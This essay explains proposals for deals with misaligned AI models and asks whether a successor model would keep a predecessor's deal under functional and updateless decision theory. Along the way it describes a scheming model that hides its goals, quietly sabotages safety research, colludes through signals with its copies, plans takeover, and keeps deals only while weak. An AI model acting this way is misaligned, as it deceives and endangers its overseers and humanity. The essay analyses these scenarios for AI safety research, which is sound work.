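# Logical counterfactuals and whether AI successors would keep their predecessors' deals

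## Deals with an AI that will be replaced, and four theories of choice

AI safety researchers use "a deal with an AI" to mean an exchange in which humans give an AI system something it values and the AI side owes something in return, part of it later. Such deals are meant for cases where training has gone wrong and a company has a model that may be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. If nobody can fix the model or be sure of containing it, perhaps the company can make a deal with it.

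Developers replace their models often, though. The model that makes a deal (the predecessor) may be out of use by the time its side of the deal is due, and a later, more capable model that never agreed to the deal (the successor) may have to carry it out. One argument that the successor would do so is that both models share a decision procedure, which links the successor's choice to what its predecessor did or to what the humans predicted. This argument draws on functional and updateless decision theory, two theories of rational choice that researchers developed largely outside university philosophy departments.

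### What each side gives

Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris set out the central proposal in June 2025 in *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its goals and acts strategically. They imagine an AI company in March 2028 whose current model, CoCo-Q, wants to seize power but knows it isn't capable enough. It mostly does its work, but sabotages safety research where nobody is likely to notice. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, which is also misaligned and far more capable, and an AI takeover eventually follows. They think a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented the takeover.

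The humans would pay the AI money. An AI is not a legal person and can't sue a company that cheats it, so the money would go to a foundation whose trustees must further that AI's interests, within the law and without endangering humanity. The AI might have the trustees invest the money for later, donate to a cause it favours, or buy computing power so that it can think over its values. In return, the AI would stop sabotaging safety work and demonstrate how it is dangerous. It would also report the security holes it knows of and the signals its copies use to collude, offer honest research ideas, and not try to take over the company.

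Humans can check some of this on the spot, such as whether a security hole exists. It is much harder to tell at the time whether the AI held back its best ideas or quietly spoiled an experiment, so the authors expect most of the money to sit in escrow until the world has settled down after the arrival of advanced AI. By then, investigators should have stronger trusted models and better interpretability tools (methods for reading a model's motives from its internals). If the company has kept good enough records, they can use these to judge what the early AI did. An AI that strongly prefers resources now to resources later would place little value on such terms.

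CoCo-Q has reason to accept because its other prospects are poor. The proposal is for "early" AIs, defined as those with no more than about a 1% chance of coming through the rapid rise of AI capabilities with significant control of the future. Such an AI should expect more capable models to make it obsolete. To keep any influence by hostile means, it needs some later model to take over the world and then be willing to do something for it. A deal with a foundation that already has the money may well look better.

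Almost all of this remains untested. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a 2026 article, describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do. One offer included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than a plain offer to bring its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment is some evidence that a present-day model responds to an offer, but it provides no evidence about successors, since no later model had to carry out any part of a deal. The article also reports that, even within a single model, it is unclear whether a deal with one chat instance or persona binds any of the others.

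### The successor's position

As written, the 2025 proposal requires nothing of CoCo-R, which is the danger that the deal is supposed to protect against. The difficulty arises when the AI side has to do some of its part after the handover. Suppose that humans give an early AI money and legal protection now, and ask in exchange that AI systems leave humanity a decent share of resources once the AIs are the stronger party. This is natural to ask for, since humans hold most of the power today and may hold much less of it later. But CoCo-R would have to keep the promise that CoCo-Q made.

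By then CoCo-R has its position, and humans cannot punish it by taking back what they gave. Nobody asked CoCo-R whether it agreed to the deal, and keeping it would use resources that CoCo-R could put toward its own goals. According to Redwood Research, a reason to hope that an AI will keep a deal even when verification comes late is that the deal gives the AI a stake in a future where humans are in control. But that stake belongs to the predecessor, CoCo-Q. A fund that pays out for CoCo-Q's benefit gives CoCo-R no reason to keep the deal unless it happens to share CoCo-Q's goals.

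A successor might owe a debt to the humans under the deal its predecessor made with them. This debt is the main subject here. The successor might also owe a debt to its predecessor for helping it into power, say by leaving a back door in the company's security. The two debts can conflict, because a predecessor that weakens the company to earn a future reward from CoCo-R betrays the humans.

The 2025 proposal discusses how a successor might help its predecessor, because humans have to offer the predecessor a better deal than the successor would. The successor might have similar goals by default, though the proposal considers this doubtful for AIs whose goals concern themselves or come from something like a random draw. The predecessor might also interfere with the successor's training to make it loyal. That seems hard too, because the company, with all its resources, has just failed to align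 a model, and the predecessor would have to do better in secret. The third route is trade, the only one that involves a debt. The successor might reward its predecessor, provided that the successor is misaligned, wins, and believes it rational to reward help it has already received.

The authors guess that this trade is "generally less promising than trading with humans" because the two models can't come to an agreement in advance. Humans already exist and can negotiate with the early AI, whereas the early AI would have to coordinate with the later one covertly or by each reasoning about the other without any contact. They compare the early AI to a man in a besieged city who opens the gates in the hope that the conquering army will reward him, though they admit the analogy may be dubious. Historically, such traitors have had mixed results. The authors also reject the idea that an AI good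 at colluding with copies of itself must be good at this kind of trade, since picking the same obvious signal as your copy is much easier than working out what a different, future mind will think it owes you.

This is a guess, with no experiment or formal model behind it, but the reason seems sound and applies more widely than the paper suggests. Humans can't negotiate with CoCo-R in 2028 any more than CoCo-Q can. So when the successor has to fulfill the deal, a human who is owed something loses much of the advantage that made trade with humans look better.

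### Four ways to evaluate a choice

Whether a successor has reason to keep a deal of this kind depends on how it evaluates its options, and decision theorists disagree about how an agent should do that. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that the main theories all tell an agent to maximise expected utility, which means imagining each available action, weighting the value of its possible results by their probability, and choosing the action with the highest total. The theories differ on what the agent should change in its picture of the world when it imagines an action, and what it should leave the same.

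In the formulas below, *a* is an act, *x* is what the agent has observed, *o* is a possible outcome, U(*o*) is how much the agent values that outcome, P is probability, and Σ means "add up over all the outcomes".

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about outcomes:

value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*, *x*) × U(*o*)

The upright bar means "given that". The agent holds fixed only what it has observed, and updates all its other beliefs as it would if it learned that it had done *a*.

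Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation:

value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*), *x*) × U(*o*)

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation. It means setting the act to *a* in the model and recalculating only the effects of that physical act. The agent holds everything else fixed, including the entire past.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision algorithm everywhere that algorithm is run or represented:

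value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | do(F(*x*) = *a*)) × U(*o*)

Here F is the mathematical function that the agent's decision process computes, and F(*x*) is its output when the input is *x*. The agent holds fixed everything that does not depend on that output. In the formula for CDT, the observation *x* appears after the bar, as a fact the agent takes for granted, while here it only specifies which output of F is being considered.

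Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that one should follow the policy that looked best from a prior held before one's observations. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. Wei Dai introduced the theory in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post that asks the reader to imagine being an AI with access to its own source code and to a string of data that holds all its memories and sensations. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the later version of the formula:

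value of policy *f* = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

*E* is a whole history of the world, the sum runs over all such histories, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent implements *f*. The agent finds the best policy before it takes any input into account. When it observes *x*, it does whatever that policy assigns to *x*. It keeps its original prior throughout. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. That would be hard for an early AI model that has to think about a cleverer one.

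FDT and UDT are closely related. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses among whole policies, though they present the simpler one. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) say the two theories are hard to compare strictly because neither has a full formal definition, and they treat both as having the same notion of dependence.

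### Three test cases

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

Someone who follows EDT treats taking one box as evidence that it is full. That choice gives her a 99% chance of the million, so it is worth $990,000 on average. Taking both is worth 1% of $1,001,000 plus 99% of $1,000, or $11,000. Someone who follows CDT reasons that her choice can't change the probability *p* that the box is full. One box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left the box empty, so she usually gets $1,000. Someone who follows FDT gets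 the same two figures as EDT and takes one box, but for a different reason. The predictor made the prediction by modelling the agent's decision function, so when the agent imagines that function giving a different answer, she must imagine a different prediction too. UDT also leads to one box, because that is the better policy to have before the predictor starts work.

The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy involves no predictor. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe two deterministic agents that know they are identical and must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Under CDT, the agent treats the probability *p* that its copy cooperates as fixed. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so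 the agent defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. Under the other three theories, the agent compares only the outcomes in which both make the same choice, so it cooperates.

This matters even if the copy is inexact. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is guaranteed to make the same choice as you 90% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. With their payoffs, cooperation has an expected payoff of 1.8 and defection 1.2, and the advantage disappears when the match falls to 75%. A successor is at best an inexact copy of its predecessor, so the relevant figure is how likely the two are to match on this particular choice.

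Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, comes closest to a deal. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city for $1,000, which the passenger can pay only on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy and will leave the passenger behind if she predicts they won't pay. For the passenger, being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

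Once in the city, a follower of CDT keeps the money because paying now causes nothing good. A follower of EDT keeps it too, because she is already safe and learning that she was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. The driver can foresee both choices, so both passengers usually die in the desert. A follower of FDT or UDT pays. If the driver reads the passenger correctly 99 times in 100, a disposition to pay costs her $10,990 on average, counting the occasional death, and a disposition to refuse costs $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, while still in the desert, followers of CDT and EDT would gladly have bound themselves to pay if they could.

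Deals with an AI that will be replaced resemble this case because the benefit comes first, the obligation comes due later, and nobody can enforce it. One large difference is that the passenger who pays in the city is the same person who wanted the lift, while a successor is more like somebody who wakes up in the city and hears that an earlier passenger promised the driver $1,000.

MacDermott and colleagues show that FDT has two separable parts: a wider notion of dependence, on which the choices of an agent's copies depend on the agent's own choice, and updatelessness, which means choosing without treating what one has already seen as settled. The table gives their verdicts for each combination, together with UDT. For the last column, they use a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares argue is the hitchhiker's problem in a different form.

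| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Dilemma against a copy | Hitchhiker in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | cooperate | refuse |
| CDT | both boxes | defect | refuse |
| Updateless CDT | one box | defect | pay |
| FDT without updatelessness | one box | cooperate | refuse |
| FDT | one box | cooperate | pay |
| UDT | one box | cooperate | pay |

A successor with a deal to honour faces both difficulties. It has already received the benefit, like the passenger in the city, and another system, whose choice it can't causally affect, made the promise. An argument from FDT therefore needs both parts of the theory.

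### Subjunctive dependence and logical counterfactuals

In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms for this wider notion of dependence, when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, and their designs may differ, but anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too. Levinstein and Soares (2020) say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that implementations of the same function have identical results for logical rather than causal reasons. The relation also holds when one system only represents the function that the other computes, as Newcomb's predictor does.

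A mere correlation is a statistical link between two choices that no shared function explains, so FDT ignores it. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Another example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary medical condition that causes both a love of smoking and cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. A simple version of EDT advises against smoking, because refraining would be good news about one's health. FDT recommends smoking, because the lesion isn't computing or modelling anybody's decision.

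To use subjunctive dependence, an agent has to imagine its own function giving an output that it does not give. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that run identical source code. One can imagine changing the result of compiling the code on one machine, which leaves the other agent unchanged. FDT instead requires imagining that the code compiles differently on every machine, which changes the other agent too.

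But what a fixed piece of code does on a fixed input is a matter of mathematics. Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that if the function in fact selects one box, the claim that it selects both is false in every possible situation, just as a wrong sum is. Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" part could not be true a counterpossible. A logical counterfactual is a counterpossible about what would be true if a fixed algorithm gave a different output from its actual one. People sometimes seem able to reason this way, as when a mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true asks what would follow if it were false, but *Cheating Death in Damascus* leaves a worked-out theory of such reasoning to future research. A successor that follows FDT and is about to keep the deal has to ask what would be true if its function had output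 "break it" instead, including whether its predecessor's conduct, or the humans' forecast of the successor's conduct, would have been different.

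## The argument that a correlated successor would keep the deal

A successor that follows FDT has a reason to keep the deal if the humans would never have granted the benefit had its function given the answer "break it". This counterfactual is odd because the successor already holds the benefit, and the argument for it takes several steps. A limited search found no published text that sets out all of these steps for a successor, so this section reconstructs the argument, mainly from work on FDT and UDT and from writing about whether AIs would keep their promises.

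Take again the deal in which AI systems owe humanity a decent share of resources later on. Let the benefit be a right for AI systems to own property, which CoCo-Q accepts in 2028, and let CoCo-R be the strongest system when the payment falls due. The argument that it will pay has five premises:

1. CoCo-R chooses by FDT or UDT.
2. CoCo-R's choice depends on the same function as something that happened earlier. This is either (a) the humans' prediction of what CoCo-R would do, or (b) CoCo-Q's own choice about whether to deal honestly.
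3. The humans' offer depended on that function's output. If the output had been "break the deal", they would probably have withheld the benefit.
4. CoCo-R values what the offer brought, and values it more than performance costs.
5. CoCo-R judges its options from before the humans made the offer, so it doesn't treat the benefit as already safe.

If all five hold, CoCo-R compares two histories. In one, its function outputs "keep", the humans probably granted the benefit, and CoCo-R ends up with the benefit minus what it gives up to keep the deal. In the other, its function outputs "break", and the humans probably granted nothing. CoCo-R prefers the first history, so it keeps the deal.

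In this argument, CoCo-Q's promise gives CoCo-R no separate reason to pay. Given the same premises, CoCo-R would pay even if nobody had promised anything and the humans had only acted on a forecast. And if the humans would have made the offer whatever CoCo-R was going to do, a promise would give it no reason to pay. This is why the argument might apply to a model that was never party to the deal.

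### Published relatives

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to stating premise 3 in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, though they reject the conclusion. They imagine a lab bargaining with its own young AI while a reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy them both. Both sides would gain from a deal. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a past promise can affect a later action only if the people who made the deal could tell an AI that would keep it from one that wouldn't. They compare the AI to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and sells broken cars to everybody else. An AI that follows FDT should behave this way. The whole argument then depends on whether humans can detect an AI that would break the deal, as a mechanic can detect a broken car, and Yudkowsky and Soares think they can't.

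*Honorable AI* is more hopeful. It proposes that humans find a human-level AI that is trustworthy enough, then let it act in the world and make itself more capable. In return, the AI would promise to stop all attempts to build artificial general intelligence for 1,000 years and to split the universe equally with humanity. The post likens this to Parfit's hitchhiker, but grants that the driver is a better mind-reader than humans would be. Most of its case rests on the AI being unwilling to lie and able to bind itself, which requires no shared function. The AI that has to keep the promise is also the one that made it, though more capable by then, whereas CoCo-R never promised anything.

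*What We Owe the Past* comes closer to the version of premise 2 that links CoCo-R to its predecessor. It suggests in a note that someone who keeps a past self's promises is taking part in a kind of trade with that self, under a standing promise among all the stages of one life. Two AI models are not obviously stages of one life, so applying the idea to them assumes much of what the argument has to show.

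Redwood Research applies the same reasoning to correlations between civilisations. It suggests in a footnote that humans might have "acausal" reasons to keep their promises to AIs, meaning reasons that don't depend on what the choice causes, because a civilisation that broke its promises would lose its correlation with civilisations that keep theirs, and they might not want to trade with it. A commenter on Redwood Research's site finds this confusing, because it isn't clear how anyone could decorrelate themselves from others like them. If we break our promises, that is evidence that similar civilisations break theirs too.

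The reader seems right, and the same point applies to CoCo-R. If its choice really is correlated with its predecessor's, it can break the deal only if the function they share outputs "break" for both. A CoCo-R that could break the deal without changing anything else would not be correlated with its predecessor.

*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* proposes that, even without a deal, a superintelligence using FDT or UDT might spare its makers because its treatment of them correlates with how other superintelligences treat theirs. It doesn't claim that this is likely. Arguments that an unaligned AI might spare humanity because of simulations or acausal trade go back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, according to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. *Message to Any Future AI*, which addresses such a system directly, includes an argument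 for benevolence based on Parfit's hitchhiker. None of these arguments involves a model fulfilling an obligation that a different model took on.

### Two versions of the correlation

Premise 2 needs a link between CoCo-R's choice and something that happened before CoCo-R existed, and the two candidates have almost opposite strengths.

The humans play the part of the predictor in Newcomb's problem. They model CoCo-R's decision function well enough that their forecast depends on its output, and they grant the benefit only if the forecast is favorable. The forecast is about the relevant decision, which is what CoCo-R does when it holds the benefit and the payment is due.

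CoCo-R doesn't exist yet when the humans make their forecast, but they can study CoCo-Q, the training plans, and how earlier models turned out. Suppose they find that 90% of past models kept small deals and expect CoCo-R to do the same. That forecast might well be accurate, but it contains no model of how CoCo-R reasons. Unless those past models ran the same function as CoCo-R, FDT treats the link between the forecast and CoCo-R's choice as a mere correlation and ignores it. So this version of the argument needs a forecast that is accurate because it depends on the function CoCo-R runs.

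Because of the link through the predecessor, the humans don't need to forecast what CoCo-R will do. They granted the benefit because they saw CoCo-Q admit its misalignment and stop sabotaging safety research. If both models run the same function, a CoCo-R that breaks the deal has to suppose that CoCo-Q cheated too, in which case the humans would probably have noticed and withheld the benefit.

CoCo-Q at least exists when the humans decide, but it faced a different choice from CoCo-R. Under FDT, an agent imagines changing its function's output for the input it actually faces, and the two models face different inputs. CoCo-Q was weak and closely monitored, and its reward was still to come, whereas CoCo-R is strong, nobody can stop it, and the reward has arrived. The same function can output "keep" for the first input and "break" for the second without inconsistency.

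Choosing a whole policy, as UDT does, doesn't remove the problem by itself, because "keep deals while weak and break them once strong" is a valid policy. The two models' choices are linked only if the relevant function ignores the difference in power, so that both models answer the same question, such as "do I carry out deals that were worth making for the AI side?" This is a lot to assume about a schemer, because an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough not to has a decision procedure built around the difference in power. If Anyone Builds It makes a related point about a single AI that matures, comparing its early promises to those an adult made at age four.

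The two versions can also be combined. The humans might forecast CoCo-R by studying CoCo-Q, assuming that the two will decide alike. The forecast is then reliable only to the extent that the models resemble each other.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities. Suppose the successor gains B = 10 from the benefit and loses C = 3 by performing. Humans grant the benefit only if they predict that the successor will perform, and their prediction is right with probability *p*, whether the successor is a keeper or a breaker. Assume for now that the prediction depends on the successor's function.

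A successor whose function outputs "keep" gets the benefit when the humans read it correctly, and then pays. If they misread it, it gets nothing and owes nothing. A successor whose function outputs "break" gets the benefit only when the humans make a mistake:

value of keeping = *p* × (B − C) = 7*p*

value of breaking = (1 − *p*) × B = 10 × (1 − *p*)

Keeping the deal is worth more than breaking it when *p* is greater than B/(2B − C), which is 10/17, or about 0.59. If the humans are right 90% of the time, keeping the deal is worth 6.3 and breaking it is worth 1.

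The 59% accuracy that the humans need depends heavily on how much the successor gives up by keeping the deal. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent gives up only a thousandth of the million by taking one box, so one-boxing is the better choice as soon as the predictor is right slightly more than 50% of the time. A deal about humanity's share of the future may require the successor to give up a far larger fraction. If half the universe is at stake, as in *Honorable AI*, and B stands for having the whole of it, then C would be 5 and the humans would need to be right more than two thirds of the time. At C = 9, they would need to be right about 91% of the time.

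Humans could partly compensate for a less accurate forecast by offering more. With C fixed at 3, doubling the benefit to 20 lowers the threshold from 0.59 to about 0.54. But the threshold stays above 0.5 however large the benefit, so no offer gives the successor a reason to keep the deal if the humans' forecast is no better than a coin toss.

Humans who demand more because they doubt the AI may turn a deal that a successor would have kept into one that it would break. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a survey from April 2026, suggests that people underrate how hard it is for AIs to make credible promises about things humans can't verify soon. It also notes that a generous enough offer can partly make up for low credibility. When the AI side lacks credibility, it has to be the generous one, which means a larger payment to humans. But a larger payment raises C,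 so the humans have to predict better before the successor has reason to pay at all.

In the same example, the humans might forecast the successor's choice from their reading of its predecessor. Suppose they read CoCo-Q correctly 95% of the time, and CoCo-Q and CoCo-R would make the same choice 70% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the humans are right about CoCo-R when they read CoCo-Q correctly and the models agree, or when they misread CoCo-Q and the models differ. That happens 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 68%, of the time, which is enough for a deal that costs 3 and barely enough for one that costs 5. Better interpretability tools for CoCo-Q could raise the figure to at most 70%, because the remaining errors come from the difference between the models.

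### When the benefit is already in hand

All these calculations are made from the standpoint before the offer, as premise 5 requires. If the successor instead uses its observation that the humans have granted the benefit, keeping the deal is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and breaking it is worth 10. The successor then breaks the deal even if the humans are right 99 times out of 100, because their accuracy no longer enters the calculation.

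Premise 5 is harder to accept here than in the hitchhiker's case because CoCo-R, unlike the hitchhiker, never faced the offer while it was open. AI systems already had the benefit when CoCo-R was created, and it may have learned about the deal from its training data as settled history. To satisfy premise 5, it has to reason, as UDT requires, from a point of view where the offer is still open.

### Doubt about the dependence

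So far the successor has been certain that the offer depended on its function. A real successor would hardly be certain, given how much premise 2 assumes. Let *q* be its credence that the dependence is real. If it isn't, assume that the benefit comes with a chance of 0.5 whatever the successor does:

value of keeping = *q* × *p* × (B − C) + (1 − *q*) × 0.5 × (B − C)

value of breaking = *q* × (1 − *p*) × B + (1 − *q*) × 0.5 × B

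With *p* = 0.9 and C = 3, keeping the deal is better by 5.3 (6.3 versus 1) if the dependence is real. If it isn't, the successor loses 3 and gains nothing in the half of cases where it has the benefit, an average loss of 1.5. Keeping the deal is therefore better when *q* is above 1.5/6.8, or about 0.22. At C = 8, the gain falls to 0.8 and the average loss rises to 4, so *q* has to be above about 0.83.

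| Cost of performing (B = 10) | Accuracy *p* needed if the dependence is certain | Credence *q* needed if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.91 | no credence is enough |

The argument works surprisingly well for small deals. A successor that thinks the idea of shared functions is probably mistaken could still keep a deal in which it gives up 3, as long as it gives the idea a one-in-four chance of being right. It would have to be almost convinced of the idea to keep a large one. People who hope to rely on this argument would do better to ask a successor for a small share of its resources than for half of them.

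A chance of 0.5 favors the argument, however. The lab with a reckless rival two months behind it may be so desperate that it would grant the benefit whatever it expected the AI to do later. If the benefit is certain to come when the dependence is absent, the successor loses the full amount C by keeping the deal in those cases, and the thresholds for *q* rise to about 0.36 at C = 3 and 0.91 at C = 8.

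It's also questionable whether *q* makes sense at all. If there is no fact about what would have happened had a fixed function given a different output, then it's unclear what *q* is a probability of. Some of the successor's doubt about the dependence is about ordinary facts it hasn't yet found out, such as whether the humans really looked at CoCo-Q's behaviour before they decided, but not all of it is. No value of *q* helps if premise 5 fails, because a successor that takes the benefit as given is back to comparing 7 with 10.

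### Which premises the objections attack

Objections to FDT as a theory of rational choice are objections to premise 1. The best-known ones describe cases in which an agent following FDT accepts a loss it can foresee. These cases also raise doubts about premise 5, because the agent accepts the loss as a result of reasoning as if something it knows were still unsettled.

Premise 1 also includes a prediction about what training will produce, so someone could accept FDT as the correct theory and still doubt that CoCo-R will follow it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time and sketches some basic results for expected-utility maximisers under several versions of UDT. Results like these might apply to a model that designs its own successor, but they are less useful for CoCo-R if a company trains it for the company's own purposes and no earlier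 model helps decide how it reasons.

Premises 2 and 3 both rely on a logical counterfactual, because each requires a definite answer to what would have happened if the function had output "break". A critic who thinks such conditionals have no definite answers will therefore reject both versions of the correlation. Formal work on programs that reason about their own output is also relevant to both premises, because it tests whether an agent could work out the answers correctly.

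The objection that there is no fact about when two systems run the same algorithm is narrower and targets premise 2. It is most serious for the link through the predecessor, which requires two differently trained models in different situations to count as one function. It is less serious for the link through the humans' prediction, but still a problem, because a rough human picture of an AI's reasoning may not count as representing the AI's function either.

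Some of the theory's defenders accept premise 1 but still expect the successor to break the deal. They mainly dispute premise 3, because they doubt that humans can make an offer that depends closely enough on what a much more capable AI would later do.

Whatever one's philosophical views, Premise 4 fails when the benefit is a fund for CoCo-Q's private goals and CoCo-R doesn't share them. A right to own property that extends to every later model is more likely to satisfy the premise than money in CoCo-Q's name. So humans who want a successor to keep the deal should offer something the successor will also want, which means guessing the goals of a model that nobody has trained yet.

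## Supposing that a fixed algorithm had a different output

Suppose that CoCo-R's function outputs "keep" when the payment is due. FDT has CoCo-R consider what would have happened if the function had output "break", which is as impossible as 2 + 2 equalling 5. Mathematicians tell functions apart by their outputs, so a function that output "break" on the same input would be a different function.

FDT's defenders admit that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares call this its "main drawback" compared with CDT. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares leave that account to future work, along with a notion of similarity between algorithms, which a full version of FDT also needs. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) had already argued in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that decision theory needs suppositions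 of this kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation that takes any logical sentence and returns the probabilities an agent should hold if that sentence were true. For instance, it could give the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define such an operation, so they assume that the agent already has a graph showing which facts depend on which, including the output of the agent's function. The agent sets that output to a chosen value and recalculates the facts that depend on it. They call finding such a graph by observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

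For the deal, the graph has arrows from the function's output to CoCo-R's act and to the humans' forecast, and from the forecast to the benefit. In the earlier example with a forecast that is right 90% of the time, keeping the deal was worth 6.3 and breaking it was worth 1. If we delete the arrow from the output to the forecast and assume the benefit arrives half the time regardless, keeping is worth 3.5 and breaking is worth 5. FDT therefore recommends keeping the deal if the graph includes that arrow and breaking it if the graph doesn't, but FDT has no rule for when to include it.

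Yudkowsky and Soares regard this difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They argue that people reason well enough about unproved conjectures and notice when somebody is predicting them, and that an agent needs only a narrow range of these conditionals, such as those about how a predictor's forecast would change. The imagined cases, they say, are only tools, like notes on scratch paper, and don't have to describe another world. This seems fair, but the comparison with conjectures works best while CoCo-R is undecided. CoCo-R may foresee its own answer long before it has to act, and it would then be like a mathematician who has proved a conjecture and has no obvious way to ask what would follow if it were false.

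### What follows from a false sum

In December 2018, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post that includes parts of his referee report for a journal on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He writes that, as far as he knows, nobody has a good model of what it is to suppose an impossible proposition, and he lists several things that might go wrong.

Mathematicians suppose false things when they argue by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and see what follows. In such proofs they accept every consequence of the supposition, including contradictions, and everything follows from a false mathematical claim. By that standard, if CoCo-R's function had output "break", the humans would have both withheld the benefit and granted it. In Schwarz's example about Newcomb's problem, the box would likewise have contained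 a round square. CoCo-R therefore can't compare its two options, because every outcome follows from the one it won't take.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Philosophers often evaluate a conditional by looking at the closest world in which its "if" part is true. MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Either mathematics as a whole is radically different there, or a contradiction is provable and every mathematical claim is true. Since the laws of nature depend on mathematics, he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, and so without anything of value. This would make "break" a terrible option for CoCo-R, but it would make "keep" just as terrible for a successor whose function in fact outputs "break". Each would therefore find a reason to do what it was going to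 do anyway.

Yudkowsky and Soares's graph avoids both results because the agent recalculates only what lies downstream of the output and ignores what the rest of arithmetic would imply. But somebody has to decide that the humans' forecast lies downstream and that atoms don't. A theory of counterpossibles ought to explain that judgement, which seems obvious here but is much less obvious when the question is whether an earlier AI model lies downstream. MacAskill considers FDT a "promissory note" as long as it lacks such a theory.

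Schwarz also worries that the agent's credences may stop being probabilities. Under the rules of probability, an agent that is certain of some claims must also be certain of whatever they entail. While CoCo-R imagines breaking the deal, it should presumably remain certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. If it starts to wonder whether 0 = 1, Schwarz says, all bets are off. But these axioms entail that its function outputs "keep". So CoCo-R is certain of the axioms and also certain, for the sake of argument, of something they rule out. MacAskill also mentions this doubt about whether FDT's probabilities exist.

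If the chance of getting the benefit and the chance of not getting it can add up to more than one, expected values such as 6.3 and 1 mean very little. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a theorem by James Joyce covers FDT. Theorems of this type show that an agent whose preferences meet certain basic conditions will maximise expected utility, and they are one of the main reasons for thinking that agents should do so. Joyce's proof assumes that credences stay coherent under a supposition, so Schwarz doubts that it applies to FDT.

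We understand fairly well how to suppose that one event had gone differently. If a glass had fallen at noon, the morning would have been the same, and there would be broken glass on the floor. But a function's output has no time or place. To suppose that CoCo-R's function outputs "break" is to suppose something about every system that ever ran or represented it, perhaps including some that existed before CoCo-R, so there is no earlier period to hold fixed. Schwarz thinks we lack good models for general suppositions like this, even when what they suppose is possible.

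Schwarz's last worry matters most for deals. Say FDT gives one output for problem P and another for a different problem P′. An agent that supposes a different output for P needs to know whether it may assume that the output for P′ stays the same. If it may not, Schwarz points out, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different kind of problem.

Let P be CoCo-R's problem and P′ the one that CoCo-Q faced while it was still weak. If the output for P changes but the output for P′ doesn't, CoCo-Q would have dealt honestly whatever CoCo-R does, so the link through the predecessor disappears. If both outputs change, CoCo-R keeps the deal because honesty was useful to CoCo-Q in a quite different situation. That version of the argument requires this second result, which Schwarz presents as an unwelcome side effect, and nobody has a rule that would produce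 it.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), raises the same problem with two real models, asking whether the function that Claude Opus 4.7 runs would have given a different output if the function that Claude Opus 4.6 runs had. Each output is a mathematical fact, and the blogger can't see what could settle how one such fact would change if another were false. Evidence that the two models usually agree doesn't help, because FDT is supposed to ignore merely statistical agreement.

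### Whatever algorithm the agent has

Kocurek, who favours CDT himself, thinks that the problem of counterpossibles rests on a strong assumption, and that most agents don't satisfy it.

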